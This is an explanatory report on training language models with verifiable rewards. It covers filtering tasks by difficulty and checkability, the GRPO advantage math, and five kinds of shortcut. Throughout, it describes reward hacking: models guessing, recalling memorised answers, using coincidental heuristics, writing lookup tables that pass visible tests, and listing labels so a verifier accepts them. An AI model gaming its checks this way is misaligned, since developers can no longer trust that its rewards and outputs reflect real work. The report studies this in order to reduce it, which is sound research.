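# Training language models by reinforcement learning on hard tasks with automatically checkable answers: does filtering for difficulty and verifiability reduce shortcuts?

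## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and what counts as a shortcut?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each task several times, the program marks each attempt as passed or failed, and training makes attempts like the passing ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an open family of language models, introduced the name. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second neural network, the reward model, predicts how much people would like a response. RLVR keeps RLHF's objective but replaces the reward model with the checking program. Lambert, who helped coin the term, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as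 the first models to use this training successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

A checking program also seemed harder to fool than a neural network. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen language models exploit such reward models in large-scale training. Their R1-Zero, which learned by RLVR without any human-written solutions to imitate, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. The program that graded its work checked only the final answer and the format, not the reasoning. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the hope that the model will learn, by trial and reward, the intermediate steps that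 the problem requires. But the model gets the same reward if it finds some other way to the answer.

### The training loop

A training task consists of a question and something to check the response against, either a reference answer or a set of tests. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked box, where a simple text search can find it. The verifier, the program that checks the output, compares the boxed answer with the reference answer, 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Another of Lambert's examples asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The verifier runs the model's code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and returns a reward of 1 only if all three outputs are right.

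A rollout is one complete response, including both the reasoning and the answer. The model generates words partly at random, so rollouts on the same task differ, and training depends on these differences. At each step of R1-Zero's training, the model produced 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. The verifier scored all 512 rollouts, and the training algorithm updated the model's weights before the next step began with new questions. Training ran for 10,400 steps.

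The update needs a number for each rollout that tells it how strongly to raise or lower that rollout's probability. This number is the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1, computes it by comparing each rollout with the others on the same task:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other four earn 0. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failure gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the update makes the whole text of a success more likely, including any bad steps, and the whole text of a failure less likely, including any good ones. To keep the model from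 changing too much at once, GRPO caps how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

### Pass rate, and tasks that teach nothing

A task's pass rate is the share of a model's rollouts that the verifier accepts, and it is the usual measure of difficulty. A low pass rate means the task is hard for that model at that point in its training. Pass rates can quickly go out of date as the model improves. For example, R1-Zero failed most AIME problems at the start of training but solved most of them by the end.

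A measured pass rate is also only an estimate. A model with a true pass rate of 10% on a task will fail eight times in a row about 43% of the time, so the tasks it never solves in eight tries can include difficult ones as well as impossible ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which sorts training problems this way, gives the same caveat about its hardest category.

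The pass rate also determines how much GRPO can learn from a task. If a share p of the group succeeds, [each success gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1−p))](#). Adding up the absolute values over a group of eight gives 16 × √(p(1−p)), which comes to 8 when half the rollouts succeed and shrinks towards zero at either end. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) turns this into a theorem: the spread of rewards within the group sets an upper bound on the size of the reward-driven update, and the bound is highest when successes and failures balance. (A lone success among eight still gets an individual advantage of about +2.6.)

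If all eight rollouts fail, the mean is 0, so every reward equals the mean and every numerator in the formula is 0. If all eight succeed, the mean is 1 and the numerators are again 0. The standard deviation is also 0 in both cases, so strictly the formula gives 0 divided by 0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to zero in this case, and *BV-Blend* (2026) gets the same result by adding a small constant to the denominator. A task with either outcome is a zero-variance task. Comparing its rollouts contributes nothing to the update, which leaves only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy.

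Hard tasks often produce zero-variance groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward. With eight rollouts per group, this happens less than 1% of the time for a task with a 50% pass rate, about 66% of the time at a 5% pass rate, and about 92% of the time at 1%. So developers have a reason to filter tasks by difficulty that is unrelated to shortcuts, which is to avoid spending compute on rollouts the model learns nothing from.

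### Five kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the reasoning or work that the task's designers wanted. Five kinds come up repeatedly, and different remedies work against them.

Guessing is the simplest shortcut. If a model is asked whether 2³¹ − 1 is prime, a rollout that answers "yes" without any calculation earns the same reward as one that tests the divisors. A random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess would be right one time in a thousand, though models seldom guess at random.

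A model can eliminate options only when a question lists candidate answers. Suppose a question asks for 17 × 24 and offers 407, 408, 411 and 425. Since 24 is even, the product must be even, and only 408 is. This reasoning is valid, but repeating it gives a model no practice in multiplication.

A surface heuristic is a rule that happens to work on the case at hand. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves the correct answer, 1/4. The same rule wrongly turns 26/61 into 2. When they examined correct answers from a small model trained on outcome rewards alone, they found 22 such numerical coincidences. In another 21, the model had checked a few cases and generalized the pattern to all numbers.

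A model can recall a memorised answer if the problem and its solution appeared in the text it was first trained on. Its written solution may wander and then state the right value without deriving it, which Mang and colleagues call a miracle step. They made the model answer without any reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% of the problems with other kinds of flaw. They take this as a sign of memorisation, arguing that the problems are too hard and the possible answers too varied for other explanations to account for it. The result makes memorisation likely but doesn't prove it, because 64 tries is a generous allowance and the argument depends on ruling out other explanations. Still, 64 random picks from the AIME answer range would include the correct answer only about 6% of the time, so the model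 clearly has some way of reaching the answer without the written derivation.

An output satisfies the letter of the check when it passes without doing what the task asked. Lambert's Fibonacci tests would accept a function that only looks up answers in a table mapping 0 to 0, 1 to 1 and 10 to 55. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns about this weakness in verifiers that run only visible tests. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar shortcut in logic puzzles. The model sees descriptions of several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and must state the rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the direction of each train, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". A verifier that only checks whether each train gets the right label accepts the list.

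In practice, it can be hard to tell which kind a rollout shows. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports a rollout on a geometry problem that consisted only of a boxed 40, which the verifier rewarded. The diagram had a labelled angle of 130° and a right angle. The model may have guessed, remembered the problem, or subtracted 90 from 130 because those were the numbers available. It may even have solved the problem properly without writing out the steps.

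"Reward hacking" overlaps with taking shortcuts, but writers define it differently. In this report, it means earning reward by exploiting a gap between what the verifier checks and what the designers wanted. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it more narrowly, requiring the trained reward to rise while the true objective falls. Under that definition, a model that guesses a little more often while also getting better at mathematics would be taking shortcuts but not reward hacking.

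### Reward precision

Reward precision is the share of rewarded rollouts that solved the task as intended; the rest are false positives. If three of the four successes in the earlier group of eight came from sound derivations and one from a guess, reward precision is 3/4. The guess still gets an advantage of +1, the same as the three derivations. A rollout whose reasoning is sound until an arithmetic slip in the last line gets −1, as do rollouts that made no sense from the start.

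Reward precision under this definition depends on what the designers intend. If they want only right answers, a memorised answer counts as a success and precision looks high, but it can look much lower if they also require valid reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the stricter standard and labels a correct rollout "flawed" if even one of its steps is logically invalid. By that test, 20–40% of the correct rollouts from three open models were flawed, which puts reward precision at about 60–80%. When one model was then trained by RLVR, the flawed share stayed at around 30% while accuracy rose. A language model judged the rollouts, so the exact figures depend on how strict it was.

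A rollout can contain an error without taking a shortcut. In one example from Mang and colleagues, a solution finds x = −5 where the true value is 5, but the problem asks only for |x|, so the sign error happens not to affect the answer. A shortcut can also be hidden behind reasoning that looks sound, since a model that has memorized an answer may still write a tidy derivation for it.

A model's answers can also improve during training while its stated reasoning does not. In tests on problems that combine images and text, *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that RLVR raised the share of correct answers but did not change the share that were both correct and consistent with the model's stated reasoning. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) describes a starker case, in which a model had to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers and the reward depended only on the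 answer. Within a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave terse answers. Compared with before training, a majority vote over its answers was more accurate, but the model did worse when checked on the exact subsequence.

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR amplifies false positives or inherits them from the original model and leaves their share unchanged. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes both positions and tests them on a tiny network that learned to multiply single digits, with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer on each of 64 problems. It measures the "hack fraction", the chance that a rewarded answer is a false positive, which is one minus reward precision. The hack fraction began at about 0.13. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, it fell to 0.025. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer,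 it ended at 0.16 on average, though the ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 and the median finished slightly below the starting point. The verifier made the same number of errors in both conditions. At least in this toy setting, counting a verifier's errors is not enough to predict reward precision after training.

### The two hypotheses

Guo and colleagues believe that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power bring out a model's capacity to reason. This naturally suggests that a developer can keep shortcuts out by training only on tasks that are hard and reliably checkable. That idea combines two hypotheses, because difficulty and checkability would have to prevent shortcuts in quite different ways.

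One argument for filtering by difficulty is that harder tasks leave less room for shortcuts. If an answer takes ten dependent steps to reach, luck and crude rules of thumb should rarely produce it, and the rollouts that earn reward should mostly be those that solve the task as intended. Let s be the chance that a rollout solves the task as intended and earns the reward, and f the chance that it earns the reward by a shortcut. Reward precision is then s / (s + f). A difficulty filter uses only the pass rate, which is s + f. Making a task harder lowers both s and f, so precision improves only if f falls proportionally faster.

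The other hypothesis is that more reliable checking stops shortcuts from being rewarded. This lowers f directly and leaves s unchanged, provided that the stricter check doesn't reject sound solutions. Helff and colleagues support this with a controlled experiment, in which they trained two identical models on their train puzzles with verifiers of different strictness. One verifier checked the labels on the original trains, and the model trained with it increasingly listed answers instead of stating rules. The other verifier renamed all the trains before checking, which leaves a real rule intact but breaks any list of names, and the shortcut never took hold in the model trained with it. The experiment covered only one family of puzzles, and the researchers already knew which shortcut they had to block. Stricter checking of a final number would not catch a model that had memorised it.

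*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report on a reasoning model, notes that some complex problems have simple answers that a model can easily guess. Such a problem can have a pass rate that suggests it is suitably hard, even when most of the rewarded answers are guesses, so the team screened for guessable answers separately from difficulty.

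## How do developers select tasks that are hard and checkable?

Developers usually collect far more problems than they train on. The company Reflection gathered several million checkable tasks for its open-weight model Beam and kept nearly one million, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers remove tasks if the verifier can't mark the answers reliably, if the model could guess the answers, or if the tasks are too easy or too hard for the model. Many also keep filtering while the model trains.

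### The Kimi k1.5 recipe

The Kimi Team published an early version of this procedure in January 2025, and most of its steps recur in later reports. The team measured each question's difficulty by having a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning answer it ten times, then calculating the pass rate. It removed most of the trivial questions but kept a mix of easy, moderate and difficult ones so that the model could learn gradually. During training, the team drew questions with probability proportional to 1 minus the model's current success rate on each. A question the model solved 20% of the time therefore came up four times as often as one it solved 80% of the time.

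To keep the tasks checkable, the team excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions because a model can answer them correctly through wrong reasoning. It gave the same reason for excluding proofs, but proofs also lack a short final answer that a program can compare with a reference.

Programming problems from the web often come without tests, so the team had a model write programs that generated 50 test cases per problem. It ran ten known solutions on each test case and kept the case if at least seven of them agreed. It then kept the problem only if at least nine of the ten solutions passed every remaining test. Filtering for checkability alone cut a sample of 1,000 contest problems to 323, which went into the training set.

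### What the guess test catches

For general question-answering tasks, the Kimi Team also asked a model to guess each answer without writing any reasoning, and removed the question if the model was right within eight tries. The team found that allowing eight tries removed most of the easily hacked questions.

The test removes most questions that are easy to guess but passes most that are only slightly guessable. If a model has probability g of guessing correctly on each of eight independent tries, the question passes with probability (1 − g)⁸. That is about 0.4% for a yes-or-no question (g = 50%) and 10% for a question with four equally plausible options (g = 25%), but 66% at g = 5% and 85% at g = 2%. Removing nine out of ten questions at g = 5% would take 45 tries.

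A small chance of guessing correctly matters most on hard tasks. Suppose a model properly solves a task in 5% of its rollouts and guesses in the rest, and each guess has a 5% chance (g) of earning the reward. Lucky guesses then make up 4.75% of all rollouts and nearly half of the rewarded ones. If the model properly solved the task half the time, guesses would make up only about 5% of the rewarded rollouts.

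The test also doesn't distinguish guesses from answers that the model remembers or works out without writing anything down. Removing problems whose answers the model remembers helps, since recall is also a shortcut. Removing problems it can solve without writing does little harm if the aim is to train written reasoning. A more serious limitation is that the test measures guessing before training starts, and a model can get better at guessing as it learns which answers are common.

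### What developers count as uncheckable

Some developers exclude only questions whose answers their verifier can't mark. *Vero* (2026), which describes a training recipe for reasoning about images, drops questions that have several separate answers. It keeps multiple-choice questions and reduces each reference answer to a single letter, which is among the easiest answers to check but also among the easiest for a model to guess.

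*Youtu-VL* (2026), a report on another model for images and text, takes the opposite approach. To make the reward more precise, it drops multiple-choice, true/false and multi-question prompts, which it considers hard to verify or open to random guessing. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, instead describes rewriting multiple-choice problems as "statement-based" ones to make them harder to solve and easier to verify robustly.

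Reflection's developers applied an unusually detailed filter for guessable questions in mathematics and science. Besides yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, they removed:

- questions whose wording gives the reader a short list of candidates
- questions about a quantity with few possible values, such as the rank of a matrix (for a 3 × 3 matrix, it can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3)
- questions whose answer is unusually common across the whole pool, such as 0, 1 or π
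- questions that a model can answer by reciting a definition or formula
- questions that accidentally give the answer away.

The rule about common answers is meant to keep a model from learning which answers to guess. The developers say they use the whole filter because guessable questions teach a model to guess partway through its reasoning instead of deriving the answer, and a model with this habit gains little from reasoning longer. When they generated new university-level mathematics questions, they also had the model solve each of its own questions and revise any that had a one- or two-line shortcut.

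Reflection's developers also found that a language model acting as judge may mark answers inconsistently. If the reference answer is 3.5 m/s, it may accept 3.51 m/s once and reject it another time. Sound reasoning can also give slightly different results depending on whether the model solving the problem uses 9.8 or 9.81 m/s² for gravitational acceleration. The developers therefore rewrote questions to state the units, the precision and any constants, and dropped requests for proofs, questions with several answers, and questions that the judge marked inconsistently.

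Choosing tasks that are checkable can conflict with choosing tasks that are hard. A single short answer is easier to mark than a proof or an explanation, but it is also easier to guess. A developer who keeps only tasks that a simple program can mark will end up with more guessable ones, and will need a separate filter to remove them.

### Wrong answer keys

Even a perfectly consistent verifier gives the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. A task with a wrong reference answer also looks very hard, because the verifier marks every correct answer as a failure. Filtering for low pass rates will therefore tend to select tasks with errors in the answer key.

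*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, reports the results of using a strong model to check the answer key. The checking model tried each problem once, and its answer matched the key for about 80% of the dataset. It tried the rest four more times, and the developers accepted a problem if any of the four answers matched, which added another 8%. The remaining 12% presumably include both problems with wrong keys and problems with correct keys that were too hard for the checking model. Accepting any match out of four is lenient, since at least one of four random guesses at a four-option question would match even a wrong key 68% of the time.

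*Youtu-VL* keeps only examples on which several existing models clearly agree, which likewise favours problems that current models can already solve. In *Falcon-H1R*, a report on a small reasoning model, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) instead removed a problem when all eight of the model's attempts failed but at least four gave the same answer. Such agreement often points to a faulty answer key, but it can also mean that the model keeps making the same mistake, and the rule then removes a problem that could have corrected it.

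Reflection's developers compared a strong model with a weak one and dropped mathematics and science questions on which the weak model did better, since those are more likely to have wrong answer keys. They kept a web-search task only if the strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher or the weak model never succeeded. The comparison also partly protects against guessing, because luck should help both models about equally.

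### Which pass rates developers keep

Once the answers are checkable, developers measure each task's pass rate and choose a range to keep. The range differs between reports. *VeriGraph* (2026), about agents that analyse data, keeps tasks with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.8. *OpenFC* (2026), about a model that checks factual claims, removes only the claims that the model always gets right.

| Report | Attempts per task | Tasks solved every time | Tasks never solved |
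|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 16 | drop, along with others mostly solved | drop |
| Chaabane and colleagues | 8 | drop | keep some |
| *Youtu-VL* | 8 | drop | keep |
| *VeriGraph* | 8 | drop, along with those solved 7 times | drop |
| *OpenFC* | 3 | drop | keep |

All five drop tasks that the model always solves. They differ on tasks that it never solves, which become useful if the model improves enough to solve them occasionally. In *OpenFC*, the model had failed all three attempts at 2,689 of the 7,483 training claims. Three attempts give little information about an individual claim, because a model with a true pass rate of 50% on a claim would still fail all three one time in eight.

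Developers say they choose these ranges mostly to make learning efficient. *VeriGraph* aims to avoid tasks on which every attempt earns the same reward, and *OpenFC* aims to save rollouts for claims that the model has not mastered. Developers cite shortcuts mainly as a reason to filter for checkability, though the *Beam Model Technical Report* also warns that impossible questions can lead to hacking.

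A low pass rate can also have causes unrelated to reasoning. Reflection's developers list missing context, formatting errors and websites that the model could not reach. Chaabane and colleagues measured pass rates with a limit of 32,000 tokens per response but allowed 48,000 in training. They removed most problems on which every attempt ran past the limit, though the model might have solved some of those with more tokens. The choice of grading model also affects which problems are kept. Mistral's developers first graded problems with an existing model, trained a stronger model on the ones they kept, and then had that model grade the whole original collection again. They judged that using the weaker model's grades alone would have removed valuable hard problems.

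Even with the right model and settings, eight or sixteen attempts per problem measure difficulty poorly. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied how consistently repeated measurements identify the same hard problems, using a small model and 1,023 mathematics problems. They called a problem hard if its pass rate was at most 10%. To measure agreement between two separate evaluations, they divided the number of problems labelled hard in both by the number labelled hard in at least one. They estimated agreement at 0.63 with eight attempts per problem and 0.73 with sixteen. Reaching 0.80 took about 40 attempts, and 0.90 would take 242.

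The exact numbers depend on how many problems lie near the cutoff. Some problems that had looked impossible were also solvable with more attempts. An earlier selection rule had discarded 218 problems because they earned no reward in a training run, but when Chakma and colleagues gave the model 128 tries at each, it solved 116 of them at least once.

### Filtering before and during training

A filter that developers apply once, before training, goes out of date as the model improves. Reflection's model reliably solved about 10% of its competitive programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end. After Chaabane and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone, many of their programming problems that had been unsolvable became solvable.

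One remedy is to filter again between stages of training, as the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes. Another is to filter at every step, using the rollouts that training needs anyway. DAPO, a 2025 training method, popularized this approach as "dynamic sampling". According to *ThinkPrior* (2026), DAPO builds each update only from groups whose rewards differ. But the model must generate a full group of rollouts before the algorithm can detect that the group is useless. *ThinkPrior* tries to reduce that waste by estimating difficulty from other evidence before the model being trained attempts any tasks.

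Discarding groups also leaves the training batch with too few examples. Chaabane and colleagues tried three solutions: drawing more problems until the batch was full, accepting a smaller batch, and duplicating some of the remaining examples. Drawing more problems gave the most stable training. The researchers stored surplus rollouts for later batches, which reduced the number of generation calls by about 30%.

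*Youtu-VL* combines both kinds of filter. Its developers drop always-solved tasks before training, then discard groups whose rewards vary less than a set threshold during training. They need a threshold because many rewards are fractions, such as how closely a predicted box matches the true outline of an object. They also require at least one rollout per group to receive a positive reward.

Filtering during training adapts to the model's current ability, but it uses only the rewards. If the model can't solve a task but can guess the answer with probability 25%, a group of eight rollouts will contain both successes and failures about 90% of the time, so the filter will usually keep the task. If the model couldn't guess the answer either, every rollout would fail and the filter would drop the task. Among tasks the model can't solve, dynamic sampling therefore favours those with guessable answers,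 which makes it more important to screen for guessing beforehand.

### Which filters developers have tested

Researchers can test a filter directly with an ablation, training with and without it. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, did this for difficulty, using a model with 3 billion parameters and averaging its scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 26.3% both without a filter and when tasks were filtered once in advance by its own pass rates. Filtering by a larger model's pass rates instead gave 28.4%. Keeping a balanced middle range of difficulty during training raised the average by 4.2 points for this model and by 4.5 points for one with 7 billion parameters.

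The comparison favours filtering during training, though some of the benchmarks are small. The AIME test had 30 problems, so each was worth 3.3 points. The 10-point AIME gain that Bae and colleagues highlight for the smaller model therefore means three more problems solved, enough to raise a five-benchmark average by two points.

Chakma and colleagues found that changing which hard problems they removed had much less effect. One version of their removal rule took out 5.0% of the usable training signal and another took out 27.6%, but the resulting models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on new problems. The experiment was too small to show that the two versions were equally good, but it suggests that a filter can be quite unreliable on individual problems without much harming the overall result.

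The Kimi Team found that training on a mixed set of questions and then on hard ones alone worked better than sampling evenly throughout. It did not run a similar comparison for the guess test. *Youtu-VL* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* also support their filters for guessable questions with argument rather than experiment, saying that lucky answers make the reward less precise or teach the model to guess. The ablations of difficulty filters measured accuracy or training stability, which don't show how many rewarded rollouts took a shortcut.

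## Why might harder tasks discourage shortcuts, and why might they encourage them?

Choosing harder tasks might discourage shortcuts because it removes some tasks that a model can pass by guessing. A model that can only guess still gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, so a developer who drops tasks with high pass rates will drop some guessable tasks along with those the model can solve. But harder tasks might also encourage shortcuts, because a model seldom solves them properly, and lucky answers can then make up a larger share of the rewarded answers.

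### The case for hard tasks

A task's pass rate includes rollouts that earn the reward without solving the task as intended, so a cap on the pass rate also caps the share of such rollouts. If a developer keeps only tasks with pass rates under 20%, the filter will remove most questions that the model answers by picking at random between two options (50%) or among four (25%). A few will get through because eight or sixteen attempts give a noisy estimate of the pass rate. Trick questions will also get through if the model leans towards a wrong option.

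Whether a cap on pass rates helps depends on why the pass rates were high. Suppose half the questions in a collection are yes-or-no questions that the model can only guess. The rest are open questions that it solves properly in 10% of rollouts and otherwise gets right by luck 0.2% of the time. About 17% of the rewards then go to proper solutions, and removing questions with pass rates above 30% raises this share to 98%. Now suppose instead that the model properly solves half the questions in 50% of rollouts and the rest in 2%, and that when it doesn't solve a question properly, it still gets the right answer 2% of the time. The same cap then lowers the share of rewards that go to proper solutions from 95% to 51%, because it removes the questions that the model was usually solving properly when it earned a reward.

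The caps that developers report are too loose to prevent much guessing. *VeriGraph*'s limit of 0.8 rules out only tasks with g above 80%, and *OpenFC* drops only the claims that the model always gets right.

Crude rules of thumb should also fail more often on long problems. If a careful derivation gets each step right 95% of the time and a rule of thumb 80% of the time, the rule of thumb does almost as well on a one-step problem. Over ten steps, the derivation succeeds 60% of the time and the rule of thumb 11%, so a right answer is much better evidence of careful work than it is on a one-step problem.

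But this works only for shortcuts that have to go through the steps. A model that remembers the answer or guesses a plausible number skips the steps, so its chance of success doesn't depend on how many there are. If jumping to the answer works 2% of the time, it is much less reliable than a derivation that succeeds 60% of the time on a ten-step problem. On a hundred-step problem, the derivation succeeds only 0.6% of the time, so jumping to the answer is more likely to succeed.

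A little evidence from inside models suggests that easy tasks encourage direct answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to track how training changed a model. Easy problems mainly strengthened features linked to direct answers and basic computation, and weakened those linked to deliberate reasoning. Medium-difficulty problems strengthened both computation and multi-step reasoning. This fits the case for avoiding easy tasks, but a stronger direct-answer feature isn't necessarily a sign of shortcuts, because answering an easy problem directly is often efficient. The findings don't favour the hardest tasks either, because their reasoning features were useful only when the model happened to produce a successful attempt.

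### Why intermediate tasks teach fastest

Developers who want fast learning often choose tasks of middling difficulty, and Bae and colleagues give a mathematical reason. They consider the ideal result of training on a task, which is the model that earns the most reward after subtracting a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. This model's odds of producing a rewarded rollout are e^(1/β) times the starting model's.

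The further this ideal lies from the starting model, the more there is to learn from the task. Bae and colleagues measure the distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a task with pass rate p, it is

distance = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

and they give it a lower bound:

distance ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

If a model solves a task with probability p and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). This variance is zero if the model always or never succeeds, peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, and is only about 0.02 at a 2% pass rate. Bae and colleagues conclude that the expected improvement from a task is at least proportional to this variance, which makes tasks of intermediate difficulty the best to train on.

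The inequality is only approximate. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the distance is 0.120, slightly less than the supposed minimum of 0.125. The approximation is good when the drift penalty is strong but poor when it is weak. At p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the distance is 4.3, far below the supposed minimum of 12.5. With β this low, the distance peaks at a pass rate of about 10%. Other evidence also supports choosing problems with intermediate pass rates. Under GRPO, the total size of the advantages peaks when half the rollouts succeed, and Bae and colleagues' own experiments favoured a balanced range.

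All of this concerns how fast a model learns from the reward. The pass rate p doesn't show what kind of reasoning the reward reinforces, because it counts every rewarded rollout, however the model reached the answer. If a model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, its pass rate is 0.5, so by this measure the question is as good a training task as any.

### When luck earns most of the rewards

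Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split the chance of a reward into the chance that the model picks the right option with valid reasoning and the chance that it does so with flawed reasoning. They call a reward in the second case spurious, and warn that spurious rewards encourage a model to keep its flawed reasoning.

The calculation that follows is not in their paper, but it starts from the same split. As before, s is the chance of a rewarded proper solution. Each of the other rollouts earns the reward with probability g, so shortcuts earn a reward in a share (1 − s)g of all rollouts, and

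reward precision = s / (s + (1 − s)g)

If g = 2%, a developer could easily miss that the task can be guessed, since it would usually pass an eight-try guess test. When the model solves the task properly in half its rollouts, about 2% of the rewards go to shortcuts. That share rises to about half when the model solves the task in 2% of its rollouts, and to 91% when it solves it in 0.2%. The share rises because the model produces fewer proper solutions, while its chance of guessing correctly stays the same.

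Making the answer harder to guess restores precision, but a further fall in s can undo the gain. When s is 2%, cutting g to 0.2% brings precision back to about 91%, but if s then falls to 0.2% as well, precision drops back to 50%. For small s, precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of g to s, so g has to fall about as fast as s to keep precision steady. For 90% precision, g can be at most 11% when s is 50%, 1.2% when s is 10%, and 0.23% when s is 2%.

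To enforce limits this low, a guess test would need about 114 tries per task to remove 90% of tasks whose g is 2%, and about 1,150 to remove 90% of those whose g is 0.2%.

This problem is hard to detect from pass rates. With g at 2%, a task that the model properly solves 2% of the time has a pass rate of about 4%, and one that it solves 0.2% of the time has a pass rate of about 2.2%. Both tasks look very hard, but precision is 51% on the first and 9% on the second. Setting a minimum pass rate keeps precision high if g is small. When g is 2%, tasks with pass rates of at least 10% have precision of at least 82%, and a minimum of 25% raises this to 94%. But on a four-option question, the model could reach a 25% pass rate entirely by guessing.

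How easy a multiple-choice question is to guess depends on how plausible its wrong options are, as well as how many options it has. Guo, Ge and colleagues model g, the chance that flawed reasoning still ends in the right option, as a mixture of random picks, which succeed with probability 1/n when there are n options, and a systematic preference for the right option. Suppose a question has ten options, half the flawed rollouts pick at random, and the other half choose the right option 60% of the time because the wrong ones look implausible. Then g is 5% + 30% = 35%, compared with 10% if every flawed rollout picked at random. Adding options would reduce only the random part, but making the wrong options more plausible would reduce the preference for the right one.

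### What GRPO does with a lone success

GRPO gives each success more weight when successes are rare. In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of four successes gets +1. (These figures use the standard deviation calculated by dividing by the group size; dividing by one less gives 2.47 and 0.94.) *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* warns that this can amplify rollouts that were rewarded by accident. A hard problem does little harm if the model never solves it, but one accidental success can produce a large update.

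If the only success in the group is a guess, it also gets all of the upward push, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. In a group with three sound solutions and one guess, three quarters of the upward push goes to the sound solutions.

But the total push from a hard task, meaning the sum of the positive advantages in a group, is smaller. A lone success gets an advantage of 2.65, while four successes get a total of 4, and many groups on a hard task contain no success. The table shows the net effect for g = 2%, averaged over all the groups of eight that a model might produce.

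| Chance of a proper solution (s) | Pass rate | Share of rewards earned by shortcuts | Average push on proper solutions | Average push on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2% | 3.64 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 22% | 7% | 2.61 | 0.21 |
| 2% | 4% | 49% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 0.2% | 2.2% | 91% | 0.04 | 0.40 |

When s falls from 50% to 2%, the total upward push shrinks to about a fifth of its original size, but the part that goes to shortcuts grows about fivefold. If the task becomes even harder, the push on shortcuts hardly changes, while the push on proper solutions falls almost to zero.

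Dividing by the standard deviation explains only part of this. Without that step, the push on shortcuts would still grow nearly fourfold as s fell from 50% to 2%. More rollouts fail to solve the harder task, so more of them can get lucky, and each lucky one scores further above the group average because that average is lower.

### Whether a rewarded shortcut spreads

A shortcut can earn many of the rewards on a task and still become rarer. GRPO compares rollouts with one another, so a way of answering should spread only if the rollouts that use it do better than average. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general form of this rule. They call any measurable property of a response a trait, and show that an update changes the average level of a trait by

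change = Cov(ω, trait)

where ω is a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. The covariance is positive if responses with the trait gain more probability than others, and the reward doesn't have to target the trait for this to happen.

Suppose a model faces a question with four options. In half its rollouts it works the problem out, and in the other half it guesses at random, which succeeds 25% of the time. If working it out succeeds 50% of the time, guesses earn a third of the rewards, but guessing should still decline because it succeeds less often than reasoning. If the problem is harder and reasoning succeeds only 10% of the time, guesses earn 71% of the rewards and guessing should spread. A shortcut can therefore earn a large share of the rewards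 without spreading, but a task can be hard enough to make it spread if reasoning succeeds less often than the shortcut.

Soubki and colleagues varied how often a shortcut succeeded. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on four-option arithmetic questions and added a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. They then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong hints, checking whether its answer changed when the hint did.

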